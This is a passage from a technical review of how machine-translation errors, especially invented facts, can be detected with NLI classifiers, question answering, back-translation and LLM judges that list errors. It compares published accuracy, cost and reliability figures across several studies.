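The figures are the number of pairs each detector accepted, so lower numbers are better in the negated columns. In Spanish, direct NLI caught 34 of the 39 reversals and COMET-QE caught one. Some of the edits were defective, such as "not non-diabetic", so a perfect score may not have been possible. Direct NLI also rejected 11 of the 100 correct translations, a rate that would produce 44 false alarms in a report of 400 sentences.

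These results may not carry over to inserted facts, because negation produces a contradiction, while an addition such as "at six hospitals" should only produce a neutral verdict. Wang and Hu also did not test LLM judges or newer quality scores such as xCOMET. None of these translation studies inserted a short, plausible fact into a long document.

### Weak languages

The Yoruba columns show how badly direct NLI can fail. The classifier had no NLI training data in Yoruba, and it gave even correct translations almost no probability of entailment. Wang and Hu had to set the threshold at 0.0007 to accept 90 of 100 correct translations. At that threshold, the detector also accepted 88 of 100 translations of entirely different sentences.

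Translating back into English helped in Yoruba, but round-trip NLI still accepted 30 of the 39 reversals. Requiring both round-trip NLI and LaBSE to accept a translation cut that number to 22, but the two together accepted only 75 of 100 correct translations.

Another option is to train a detector for the language in question. The Sinhala–English detector in *Fact over Fiction*, which labels words instead of testing entailment, reached an F1 of 0.841 on planted errors. It flags a sentence if it marks even one word, so the correct words in a long sentence can't outweigh a short error. However, only 239 of its 7,500 damaged examples started from a changed number.

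LLMs can also act as the classifier, with mixed results so far. In *Cross-Document Cross-Lingual NLI via RST-Enhanced Graph Fusion and Interpretability Prediction* (2025), the best LLM given a few examples was the small Qwen3-8B, with an F1 of 59.9 across languages and 67.3 when the same texts were all in English. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) tested two newer small models on Hebrew pairs whose contradictions came from edits such as swapped names and shifted numbers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.788 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.728, while two human annotators scored 0.822 and 0.890. Contradictions were the hardest class for both people and models. Larger models would probably do better, but neither study tested translations.

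### Missing context and borrowed knowledge

A translator can also rely on evidence outside the sentence pair being checked. When "its" missile program becomes North Korea's, as in the case from Vasileva and Sim, a classifier given only that source sentence should label the pair neutral, even if the previous source sentence names the country. Adding earlier source sentences to the premise is the obvious remedy. When Laban and colleagues used two document sentences as the premise instead of one, balanced accuracy rose only from 74.4 to 74.7 per cent, though they were testing summaries and not pronouns specifically. A longer premise is also less like the short sentences in the training data.

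The same example can go wrong in the opposite direction. If the source never names the country, a classifier that has learned to associate nuclear and missile programs with North Korea may still assign a high probability of entailment. Clinical trials and hospitals have a similar association. For this reason, Laban and colleagues separate consistency from accuracy and treat a true detail as inconsistent if the document doesn't contain it. The tests above did not measure how often world knowledge hides an insertion in a translation, so its frequency is unclear.

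One way to test whether a detector ignores the source is to replace the source and see whether the verdict changes. When *Fact over Fiction* did this, its detector's AUC for whole sentences fell from 0.970 to chance, so the detector was using the Sinhala. NLI models need this check because their training data can let them predict the label from the hypothesis alone. On one existing Hebrew dataset, *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* found that a classifier given only the hypothesis chose the right label 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing.

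### Harmless changes and neutral verdicts

Strict two-way entailment rejects many acceptable translations. Khobragade and colleagues found pairs in which one side was more general than the other, so entailment held in only one direction and the product of the two entailment scores was low. Their manual check showed that the low score was not always deserved. They suggested adding external knowledge for these cases but did not test it. Explicitation causes the same problem when, for example, a translation expands "the Sambre" to "the Sambre river", which a classifier may label neutral if it hasn't learned that the Sambre is a river.

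Flagging only contradictions would avoid these false alarms, but it would also miss factual insertions that the source doesn't contradict. The German sentence doesn't contradict "at six hospitals", so the detector would flag the 420 patients but not the hospitals. For summaries without references, Chen and Eger got their best results from a score of −c, which ignores how the remaining probability divides between entailment and neutral. That score would miss the same insertions.

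## Asking questions and translating back

Question-based checking can show a reviewer which fact changed. A model writes questions about the text, answers each one from the source and again from the translation, and compares the answers. If a translation gives 420 patients instead of 240, the two answers to "How many patients took part?" will differ.

An early automatic version, MTEQA (2021), picked key phrases from a reference translation, generated questions with those phrases as answers, and tried to answer them from the machine translation. It therefore needs a reference. Two systems from 2025, AskQE and TREQA, can work from the source instead.

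### AskQE step by step

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, had in mind an English speaker who must decide whether to share a translation they can't read. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o breaks an English source sentence into short facts.
2. An entailment classifier compares the facts with the sentence and discards any that contradict it.
3. Llama 3 70B, an open LLM, writes questions from the sentence and the remaining facts, about 3.4 per sentence.
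4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
5. Llama answers each question from the source and from the back-translation.
6. A similarity measure D compares the two answers, and the score is the average over all N questions:

AskQE = (1/N) × Σ D(answer from source, answer from back-translation)

One choice for D is word-level F1, which is 1 when both answers use the same words and 0 when they share none. Translating back keeps every question and answer in English. When Ki and colleagues skipped this step and answered from the foreign text, the scores were worse at separating minor errors from critical ones.

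They tested AskQE on 971 English sentences about COVID-19 with human translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. GPT-4o damaged each translation in eight ways. Some additions only spelled out what the context implied, while others introduced new meaning. These are the average F1 scores for five of the changes:

| Change to the translation | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.840 | 0.825 |
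| Implied detail added | 0.814 | 0.796 |
| New meaning added | 0.809 | 0.797 |
| Words omitted | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Meaning reversed | 0.475 | 0.408 |

AskQE's score changes a lot when a translation reverses the meaning and noticeably when it omits something, but hardly differs between invented details and harmless additions. In French, the invented details scored slightly higher than the harmless ones. With a different D, based on sentence vectors, the two kinds of addition differed by 0.001 to 0.022 across the five languages. Ki and colleagues conclude that AskQE can detect additions that change the meaning, but differences this small give little support for using the score that way.

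The results on real errors are hard to apply to insertions, because only 44 of the 6,737 errors that professionals marked in the biomedical test set were additions. AskQE's scores agreed with the human scores more closely than those of xCOMET, MetricX or a back-translation metric, but the rank correlation was only 0.265. In a simulation where each translation was either accepted or rejected, AskQE matched the human decision 75.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 per cent for the back-translation metric and 63.8 per cent for xCOMET.

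A simpler rule in the same experiment makes that result look less impressive. It rejected a translation when the number of mismatched answers passed a threshold. With a threshold of five, it was right 74.2 per cent of the time, but since a segment had only 3.4 questions on average, it must have accepted nearly every translation. With a threshold of one, accuracy fell to 42.2 per cent. Even where the experts had marked nothing worse than a neutral error, fewer than half of the answer pairs matched word for word. An invented detail might cause only one mismatch, which would be hard to distinguish from the mismatches found in good translations.

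### Questions from both texts

AskQE has trouble with additions because it writes its questions from the source alone. For the trial sentence, a complete check would need questions from both texts:

| Question | Written from | Answer from source | Answer from translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many patients took part? | Source | 240 | 240 |
| What did the patients take part in? | Source | A trial | A trial |
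| At how many hospitals did the trial enroll patients? | Translation | Not stated | Six |

Questions that a model writes after reading only the German sentence can reveal a lost or changed fact, but they will usually miss an added one. If the translation adds a mention of hospitals, the model has no reason to ask about them.

Sometimes a broad question catches an addition by luck. One source sentence in the AskQE tests mentions "mandatory real-name registration for public transit cards", and the damaged Spanish version also requires an address. Llama answered "Yes" from both the source and the back-translation when asked whether real-name registration is mandatory, but when asked what is mandatory, it included the address in its answer from the back-translation. The averages above suggest that this happens too rarely to rely on.

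Ki and colleagues describe systems that check summaries by generating questions from the summary and comparing the answers with ones from the original document. Applying this method to translation would add a second set of questions, written from the translation.

The model that answers the questions must be able to reply that the source doesn't contain the answer. "At how many hospitals?" presupposes that there were hospitals, and a model that has to give a number might return "240". AskQE's prompt doesn't mention unanswerable questions, although Llama sometimes replied "Unknown" anyway. Legitimate explicitation would also cause false alarms, because a question about the explained detail may be answerable only from the translation.

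### TREQA and the translation it can read

TREQA comes closer to asking about the translation. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to rank translations of whole paragraphs. An LLM writes English questions with answers, and a question-answering model answers them from the source and from each translation. A trained scorer rates the similarity of each pair of answers from 1 to 5, and the average is the translation's score.

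In TREQA's "candidate-aware" mode, the LLM receives the translations as well as the source before it generates questions, so it can target places where they differ. But the prompt requires every answer to be a key phrase, concept or entity from the original passage. Since "six hospitals" isn't in the original, the prompt still gives the LLM little reason to generate a question about them. MTEQA generates questions from a reference, AskQE from the source, and TREQA from the source and, optionally, the translation. None of the three is designed to target content that appears only in the translation.

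Rewriting the prompt would be easy, but showing the question writer a translation is risky. Fernandes and colleagues found that the LLM often copied its "correct" answers from the first translation in the prompt instead of the source. When they used those answers directly, accuracy rose sharply if the better translation came first and fell below chance if the worse one did. TREQA therefore discards them and has the question-answering model answer again from the source. Without this step, a detector could record the translation's "six" as the source's answer and find no difference. Some questions also had a translation error in their wording, which answering again doesn't fix.

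The main test used 180 comparisons between translations of literary paragraphs into English, where experts had chosen the better version. Without a reference, the accuracies were:

| Method | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TREQA, questions from source only | Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% |
| TREQA, translations also shown | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.7% |
| TREQA, questions from source only | GPT-4o | 43.9% |
| TREQA, translations also shown | GPT-4o | 56.7% |
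| xCOMET | its own | 55.6% |
| GEMBA-MQM | Qwen2.5-72B | 55.0% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, and with 180 comparisons, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Showing the translations helped GPT-4o and hurt Qwen. With a reference, TREQA scored 65.0 per cent and MTEQA only 43.3.

On a second dataset, which compares Google Translate with human translators of novels, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet directly for a list of errors worked best. It beat every version of TREQA in all three languages, for example by 62.0 to 52.0 per cent for German. These are all 2024 models, and stronger ones should write better questions.

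Accuracy was 54.4 per cent when Qwen2.5-72B was given only one literary translation at a time while writing its questions, as it would be in a drift detector.

Answering questions from a foreign-language source introduces errors. On a standard set of questions written by people, Qwen's answers had a word-level F1 of 0.77 when it extracted them from English passages and 0.36 when it answered in English from German ones. Much of that drop came from wordier answers and the different prompt, since F1 on English passages also fell to 0.46 with the prompt for foreign text. But the answers were also less accurate in meaning, with the trained scorer's average rating falling from 4.76 to 4.16 out of 5. A mismatch may therefore come from the question-answering model even if the translation is correct.

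### Back-translation on its own

AskQE's fourth step can also be used by itself as a detector. The software translates the output back into the source language and compares the result with the original. For the trial report, it would translate the English back into German, and "an sechs Krankenhäusern" (at six hospitals) would appear in a sentence that didn't originally include it. Someone who reads only German could spot the difference.

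BT-Score, a metric from 2022, automates the comparison by measuring how closely the word vectors of the two texts match. On the planted COVID-19 errors, its average over the five languages was 0.916 for implied details and 0.899 for invented ones. It scored invented details lower in every language, unlike AskQE's F1. But sentence scores also vary for other reasons, and a difference of 0.017 is too small to stand out from that variation.

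Back-translation can hide an error by repairing it. If a system translates "Das ist mir Wurst" word for word as "That is sausage to me" instead of "I don't care", a literal back-translation restores the German idiom exactly, and the mistranslation gets a perfect score. To measure such losses, Ki and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether each planted error was still identifiable after back-translation. It found 87.8 per cent of the meaning-changing additions, 86.6 per cent of the omissions and 90.2 per cent of the reversals. Up to one addition in eight was therefore lost in back-translation, though GPT-4 may have overlooked some that survived.

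Round-trip translation may hide fewer idiom errors with newer translators. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested LLMs on 480 difficult samples, including idioms, cultural metaphors and texts that mix formal, colloquial and technical language. It found the models largely robust to the classic weaknesses of round-trip translation. However, the samples targeted style and figurative meaning, so they provide little evidence about short invented facts.

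Back-translation can also introduce an error that the translation never had. If the English correctly has 240 and the back-translation has 420, the detector wrongly attributes the error to the translation. How often this happens depends on the language. When Ki and colleagues used xCOMET to score the back-translations in their test, the average was 0.782 for French and 0.671 for Hindi. A second back-translation by a different system could help, because two systems are less likely to make the same error.

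These methods agree only moderately with human judgment at best. BT-Score reached 68.9 per cent in the accept-or-reject simulation, higher than xCOMET and MetricX but lower than the rule that accepted nearly everything. Ki and colleagues cite earlier work that found back-translation unreliable as the only measure of quality.

### Time and cost per page

Ki and colleagues also timed the methods on their 971 English–Spanish pairs. At their average of 24.8 words per sentence, that is about 24,000 words, or 48 pages of 500 words:

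| Method | Hardware | Approximate time per page |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 XL | One GPU | 2.5 seconds |
| BT-Score | One GPU | 2.5 seconds |
| xCOMET-XL | One GPU | 2.6 minutes |
| AskQE | Eight GPUs, plus GPT-4o | 2 minutes |

Extracting the facts with GPT-4o costs about two cents per page. At these rates, AskQE would take about two hours and cost $1.20 for a 60-page report, plus the cost of running the eight GPUs. MetricX would take two and a half minutes. The figures for AskQE and BT-Score seem to leave out the back-translation. xCOMET-XL and MetricX are about the same size, so the gap between them probably comes more from how the software was set up than from a difference between the methods.

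Writing a second set of questions from the translation would make AskQE substantially slower. Ki and colleagues suggest saving money by running an ordinary quality score first and using AskQE only on translations that fall below a threshold. This works poorly for factual insertions, because translations that contain them may still score above the threshold. In the Spanish test, MetricX's average penalty was 2.39 for implied details and 2.52 for new meaning, out of a maximum of 25.

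### Many rounds of translation

Some texts are translated more than once, for instance when a system translates from Thai to German through English. Each round treats the previous output as its source, so a faithful translator will preserve any fact invented in an earlier round.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 450 book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles of 100 to 200 words. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the English with FActScore, the share of its claims that the original text supported. This score falls when a translation adds or changes facts, but not when it only drops them.

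In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The story was repeatedly translated into Thai and back. In the tenth version, a bus received a $50,000 fine. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation and there had been an explosion. Nearly every version reads like a plausible news item.

The damage depended heavily on the language. For news articles, Mohamed and colleagues found that accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French with Llama, and more than five times as fast with Mistral. In the most complicated chain, each round translated the text through French, Thai, Chinese and German, with one of the two models chosen at random for each step. After ten rounds, the original supported only 5 per cent of the claims in the resulting text.

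Settings also made a large difference. In a smaller test through French, Llama lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, was close to zero. At higher temperatures it kept drifting. A stricter prompt also reduced the losses. Similarly, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-4o-mini, translating between English and French, soon settles into repeating the same text or alternating between near-identical versions. But a stable text can still be inaccurate. If the hospitals are added in the first round, every later round can reproduce them perfectly. A detector therefore has to compare the final text with the original, since comparing consecutive rounds would show no further change.

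These experiments can't be converted into an error rate for a single translation, because the losses didn't accumulate evenly, the models were small, and 100 round trips is far beyond normal use. Stronger models also do much better. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0 on chains of high-resource languages, although scores collapsed on chains of low-resource ones.

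Longer documents may still be a problem for large models. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) applies the logic of back-translation to document editing. A model makes a change and then reverses it, for example by splitting a ledger into categories and merging it again. A perfect model would restore the original. After ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9 per cent of the content, compared with 73.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5 per cent for GPT-5.4.

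Losses were greater in longer documents. With documents of 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3 per cent after one round trip and 91.4 after ten. With 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1 and 59.9. Across the models, roughly 80 per cent or more of the total loss came from sudden drops, in which a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points. The strongest models mainly corrupted content, while weaker ones mainly deleted it. These percentages don't carry over to translating a report, which is a different task from editing a ledger, but one clean round trip is evidently weak evidence that the next will be clean.

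The same study also shows how hard it is to compare two versions of a document, even when both are in the same language. Laban, Schnabel and Neville wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 would sharply lower a recipe's score, for example, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms would not. General-purpose similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25 per cent of the variation in those programs' scores.

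## LLM judges that list errors

When an LLM judge lists the errors in a translation, quoting each one and grading its severity, a reviewer can check every entry against the source. A single score gives the reviewer no specific errors to check.

### From a prompt to a list

GEMBA-MQM, which Kocmi and Federmann introduced in 2023, set the pattern for these judges. It uses a fixed prompt to have an LLM compare the source with the translation and list the errors, each with an MQM category and a severity. The prompt includes a few worked examples and is worded generally enough for any language pair. A short program then adds up the penalties for the listed errors.

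For the trial sentence, the ideal list has one entry, which labels "at six hospitals" as an addition of major severity. The judge needs neither a reference translation nor training on human ratings, so users can switch to a newer LLM without changing anything else.

AutoMQM, also from 2023, uses a similar prompt. GEMBA-ESA follows the ESA scheme instead, and WMT used it as a judge in its 2025 translation task.

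### A separate pass for each kind of error

GEMBA-MQM asks about meaning, grammar and terminology in one prompt. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) split these questions into three passes and give each pass only the text it needs:

- The accuracy pass reads a source segment and its translation, and looks for mistranslations, additions, omissions and untranslated words.
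- The fluency pass reads only the translated segment, and checks grammar, spelling, punctuation and style.
- The consistency pass reads the whole translated document without the source, and checks whether recurring names, terms and set phrases keep the same form.

Only the accuracy pass can catch "at six hospitals", because the other passes don't include the German sentence. The English is fluent, and the consistency pass doesn't check details that occur only once.

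Each pass grades every error from 1 to 4, with 4 for invented content, and a segment's score is minus the sum of its grades. The six hospitals would lower the score by 4 points, as much as four slight wording problems, so a reviewer needs the list of errors to tell the two cases apart.

FACET also handles repeated phrases better than a simple text search. The model quotes both the faulty words and a longer passage containing them, so the software can usually find the right occurrence.

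Kim and colleagues ran FACET on the WMT 2026 translations with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The human scores were not out yet, so they could measure how each pass changed the output but not how many of the listed errors were real. The consistency pass changed 10.1 per cent of segment scores but did not change the average ranking of the translation systems. It found few inconsistencies, which they attribute to the model's trouble keeping track of names and terms across a long document.

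Splitting the task can also make the lists worse. Popov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 look for errors of meaning and other errors in separate passes, then joined the two lists. Compared with a single pass, recall rose from 51.5 to 54.8 per cent, but precision fell from 46.2 to 37.6 per cent because the two passes produced overlapping and conflicting marks. When an LLM merged the lists, precision rose to 51.1 per cent but recall fell to 41.0 per cent.

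### Better examples and several models

Popov and colleagues ran that test while developing their own judge, ORBIT. They varied the instructions, the worked examples, the LLM and the number of calls one at a time, using 600 English–Russian translations that their linguists had annotated.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. With GPT-5.2, detailed instructions and no worked examples gave an F1 of 39.3. Adding examples from WMT's annotations lowered it to 37.0. Two examples that several linguists had annotated together, chosen to cover a wide range of error types, gave 44.8, and four did no better. With those two examples, a short prompt worked slightly better than a long one. Replacing GEMBA-MQM's original examples with these raised its F1 from 27.0 to 34.7.

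Almaghout and colleagues found that examples did not improve their judges' agreement with human annotators. The two results can both be true if the benefit of examples depends on how carefully people annotated them.

ORBIT has two versions. The simpler one calls one LLM once, with the short prompt and two examples. In the fused version, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each list the errors, and Claude merges the three lists. An LLM does the merging because the lists may describe the same error with different boundaries, categories and severities.

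| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 | Severe errors: recall | Severe errors: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-MQM, GPT-5.4 | 24.6 | 43.0 | 31.3 | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| GEMBA-ESA, GPT-5.4 | 24.9 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.7 |
| ORBIT, GPT-5.4 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 74.7 | 63.5 |
| ORBIT, three models fused | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 82.0 | 70.6 |
| One expert against the others | 46.8 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

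A flag counts as correct here if it shares at least one character with an error an expert marked. Recall on severe errors is the share of the experts' severe errors that the judge marked, whatever grade it gave them. Precision on severe errors is the share of the judge's severe flags that match a severe error.

With the same LLM, ORBIT found twice as many of the errors that experts had marked as GEMBA-MQM did, at slightly higher precision. The fused version found 82 per cent of the severe errors, a higher share than one expert found of those another expert had marked.

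Fusing two models gave an F1 of 50.5 and fusing three raised it to 52.1, but fusing five lowered it to 50.3 because the extra two flagged too much correct text. When GPT-5.4 did the merging instead of Claude, the three-model version scored 48.0, slightly below GPT-5.4 on its own. Asking GPT-5.4 to reread its own list and add anything it had missed raised recall on severe errors to 80.3 per cent but lowered overall precision to 40.5 per cent.

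A 60-page report would contain roughly 480 segments of the size used in this test. At the prices Popov and colleagues give, checking it would cost about $4 with GPT-5.4 alone and about $80 with the fused version.

### Few of the errors are additions

These scores mostly measure how well the judges find errors other than additions. More than half of the errors the experts marked in the ORBIT test were fluency errors. Overtranslation, the category closest to an addition, made up about 4 per cent, so a judge could miss every case and lose only about four points of overall recall. The figures for severe errors are more relevant, since an invented fact should count as severe, but they also include serious mistranslations.

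A judge that does well on common errors can be much weaker on additions. In the results from Almaghout and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human annotators on mistranslations as well as they agreed with each other, with an F1 of 0.37 in both cases. On additions, its F1 was less than half the annotators'.

ORBIT also rates accuracy and fluency separately. When Popov and colleagues compared two translations of the same text, the fused version's ratings matched the experts' choice of the more accurate translation 67.7 per cent of the time and of the more fluent one 73.7 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for a human expert were 67.3 and 70.0 per cent. These are overall ratings, so a single invented detail may not change which translation is rated more accurate.

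A judge can also find a serious error and grade it as trivial. GPT-5.4 marked 74.7 per cent of the severe errors, but only 61.3 per cent at level 3 or above on the five-point severity scale. For the human experts, the figures were 65.3 and 54.0 per cent. A reviewer who looks only at flags with high grades will miss some of the errors the judge found.

### Why the same judge scores 52 or 16

Popov and colleagues also tested ORBIT on five other language pairs without adapting it:

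| Test data | ORBIT fused: recall | ORBIT fused: precision | ORBIT fused: F1 | GEMBA-MQM: F1 | Human annotator: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian, expert annotation | 60.3 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 31.3 | 45.5 |
| Chinese–English, MQM | 51.7 | 48.4 | 49.9 | 35.2 | 42.9 |
| English–German, MQM | 45.2 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Czech–German, ESA | 45.3 | 22.9 | 30.4 | 19.3 | 27.2 |
| English–Italian, ESA | 70.1 | 10.5 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 22.6 |
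| English–Chinese, ESA | 64.5 | 9.2 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 16.7 |

Most of the difference comes from precision, which is much lower on the ESA data. Annotators for WMT's English–Russian ESA data spent about 68 seconds on a segment, while the ORBIT experts typically spent 14 minutes. Annotators who work quickly mark fewer errors, and when the judge flags a real error they left unmarked, it counts as a false alarm. Language also matters, since the human annotator's F1 ranges from 16.7 to 27.2 even among the three ESA sets.

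Sparse annotation can also make recall look better. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025) compared GEMBA-MQM (running on GPT-4o) and xCOMET-XXL with several sets of annotations. The two systems covered 81 to 85 per cent of the errors in WMT's own ESA data, but only 33 to 44 per cent of the errors that highly skilled professional translators found. Quick annotators presumably notice the more obvious errors.

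xCOMET's results change in the same way. On 542 documents from WMT 2025, according to *In the Blind* (2026), it found 45.8 per cent of the marked errors, compared with 18.3 per cent on the ORBIT data, but only 19.8 per cent of its flags matched one, compared with 36.4.

The rule for matching a flag to an error also affects a judge's score. Suppose an annotator marks "at six hospitals", which is 16 characters long, and the judge marks the whole 49-character sentence. The rule for the ORBIT table counts this as a perfect match. The WMT (2026) error-span task gives partial credit instead. Recall is 1 because the flag covers the whole error, but precision is 16/49, or 0.33. WMT also gives a minor error a quarter of the weight of a major one and reduces the credit when the judge and the annotator assign different severities.

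Giving partial credit for overlap puts the experts ahead of ORBIT. When Popov and colleagues scored this way, without the severity weights, Claude Opus 4.6's F1 as a single judge fell from 47.3 to 36.8, while the experts' fell from 45.5 to about 40. The LLMs tend to mark more text than the experts do, which does little harm to a reviewer who only needs to know which sentence to check. When GPT-5.4 matched the errors by meaning instead, the fused judge was ahead again, scoring 56.4 to the experts' 53.1. However, GPT-5.4 was also one of the three judges whose lists were fused.

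### Results from WMT 2025 and 2026

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large LLMs did well at comparing whole translation systems, but older metrics that use a reference translation were better on individual segments. They also describe accurate error detection, and the balance between precision and recall, as persistent problems.

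Almaghout and colleagues report that the best automatic error-detection systems at WMT 2025 reached a character-level F1 of only 9 to 13 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for human annotators. The systems' low scores are plausible, given ORBIT's results on ESA data. The human score is harder to reconcile with the 17 to 27 per cent that Popov and colleagues measured on three language pairs from the same year, even though they used a more generous matching rule. The 47 per cent may come from different languages or a different set of annotations, so the size of the gap between people and machines is uncertain.

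LLM judges did much better at predicting scores in 2026. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces some of the official results for eight language pairs:

| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET (2022) | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| GEMBA-style judge, Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
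| CometKiwi (2022) | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The segment column gives the correlation between differences in the evaluator's scores and differences in human scores. The system column gives the level of agreement about which of two translation systems is better. A perfect score is 1 in both columns.

Unlike in 2025, the strongest judges clearly beat these older metrics on individual segments without using a reference. Results depended heavily on the choice of LLM. A judge based on Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, did worse on both measures than chrF, which only counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference.

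Smaller open models may have done better than the Llama result suggests. The official findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, and WMT planned to include Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 as baselines. An organization could run such a judge on its own computers, which would help with confidential documents.

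Tencent's team also tested its own judge, TransRubric, on the same data. TransRubric gives the LLM a rubric, or list of criteria, and asks for each problem's type and severity as well as a score from 0 to 100. Running on Gemini 3.6 Flash without a reference, it scored 0.744 on segments. The official entry based on the same LLM scored 0.736, so the rubric made little difference to the scores. TransRubric's main benefit is probably that it lists the problems.

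WMT also converts error lists into scores by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. The sentence with the six hospitals would get 90, the same as a sentence with four awkward phrases.

### Whether the judge uses the source

The FluencyX experiment showed that a learned score can agree with human judgments fairly often even when it is computed without the source. Neither the WMT correlations nor ORBIT's accuracy ratings rule out that LLM judges also agree with people without using the source.

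FACET withholds the source text from the LLM in two of its three passes. Kim and colleagues reason that an LLM given the source would comment on meaning when asked to check grammar. They did not compare this design with one that provides the source in every pass, so the benefit is untested.

FACET's rankings suggest that the source can influence a judge in unhelpful ways. For Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the WMT data included machine translations that people had corrected and translations that people had written from scratch. In both languages, FACET ranked the corrected translations first and the ones written from scratch fifteenth. The corrected translations may simply have been more polished. Kim and colleagues also suggest that LLM judges without a reference may favor translations that stay close to the structure of the source and penalize freer wording. If so, the judge uses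 the source partly as a template for the translation's structure.

The most direct test of whether a judge uses the source is to change the source and see whether the list of errors changes. Gain and colleagues did this with COMET's score. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Popov and colleagues report such a test, but users can run one on their own judge. For the trial report, they could run the judge with the real German sentence, then add the six hospitals to the German and run it again. "At six hospitals" should be on the first list but not the second. If it is on both or neither, the judge's verdict on that phrase doesn't depend on the source.

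### Invented errors and missed ones

Some LLMs list far too many errors. With ORBIT's prompt and examples, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 12 non-trivial errors per segment, while a human expert marked about five. It also marked six times as many severe errors as the expert, and only 15.3 per cent of its severe flags were right. In FACET's pilot runs, GPT-4.1-mini treated "um" and "uh" in transcribed speech as translation errors, so Kim and colleagues had to tell it to ignore them. They also discarded the mildest consistency errors, because the model often mistook normal grammatical endings for inconsistencies.

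Longer instructions can make this worse. In *Rubric-as-Experts*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that describing more types of error in the prompt helped small Qwen3 models find more errors but also led them to flag more correct text. Their system therefore chooses a rubric for each sentence:

1. A small trained classifier picks up to three broad MQM categories.
2. A second classifier ends the check if the translation looks correct.
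3. Otherwise, the judge looks for errors using a short list of error types from those categories.
4. A third classifier decides whether to repeat the check with a longer list.

This worked better than giving the judge the same rubric every time, but the judge still flagged many correct words. On Chinese–English data from 2023, the version with 8 billion parameters found close to 70 per cent of the wrong words, but its F1 was only 33.8, which implies that only about 22 per cent of the words it flagged were wrong. A short list could also leave out additions, and the judge would then have no instruction to check for invented details.

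LLM judges can also miss errors, which is easier to overlook because an empty list suggests that the translation is correct. *Enemray* (2026) tested Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, on 274 translations from English into Hassaniya, an Arabic dialect. Every translation contained at least one error, but the model reported none in 227 of them. After further training on the dialect, it reported none in only 19. An empty list is therefore weak evidence of a correct translation unless the judge has proved reliable in the target language.

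Some flagged errors that look invented are real errors that the annotators overlooked. In a separate experiment on 600 segments, Popov and colleagues had experts annotate translations, read ORBIT's reports and then revise their annotations. The average number of errors they marked rose from 5.60 to 7.04 per segment, still below the 8.09 in the reports. The experts evidently accepted some of ORBIT's flags and rejected others. But reading the reports may have led them to accept doubtful flags, so the increase is only rough evidence of how many of the extra flags were right.

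### Judging its own translations

An LLM may overrate its own translations because it tends to write the wording it rates as most natural. It may also miss its own mistakes when it checks a translation. If a model adds a mention of six hospitals because trials usually take place in hospitals, the same association could make the added detail look normal when the model checks the sentence.

In *Hy-MT3*, a judge may have favored its own translations. The TransRubric score is the average from two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. Among translators that reasoned before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 94.1 points, two points ahead of the next model. With a GEMBA judge based on GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came fourth, behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

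Self-preference would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the two evaluation methods. DeepSeek also had no such advantage when it translated without reasoning, where both methods ranked it behind Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A proper test would have several LLMs translate the same texts and judge one another's work, with human ratings to show which translations were better.

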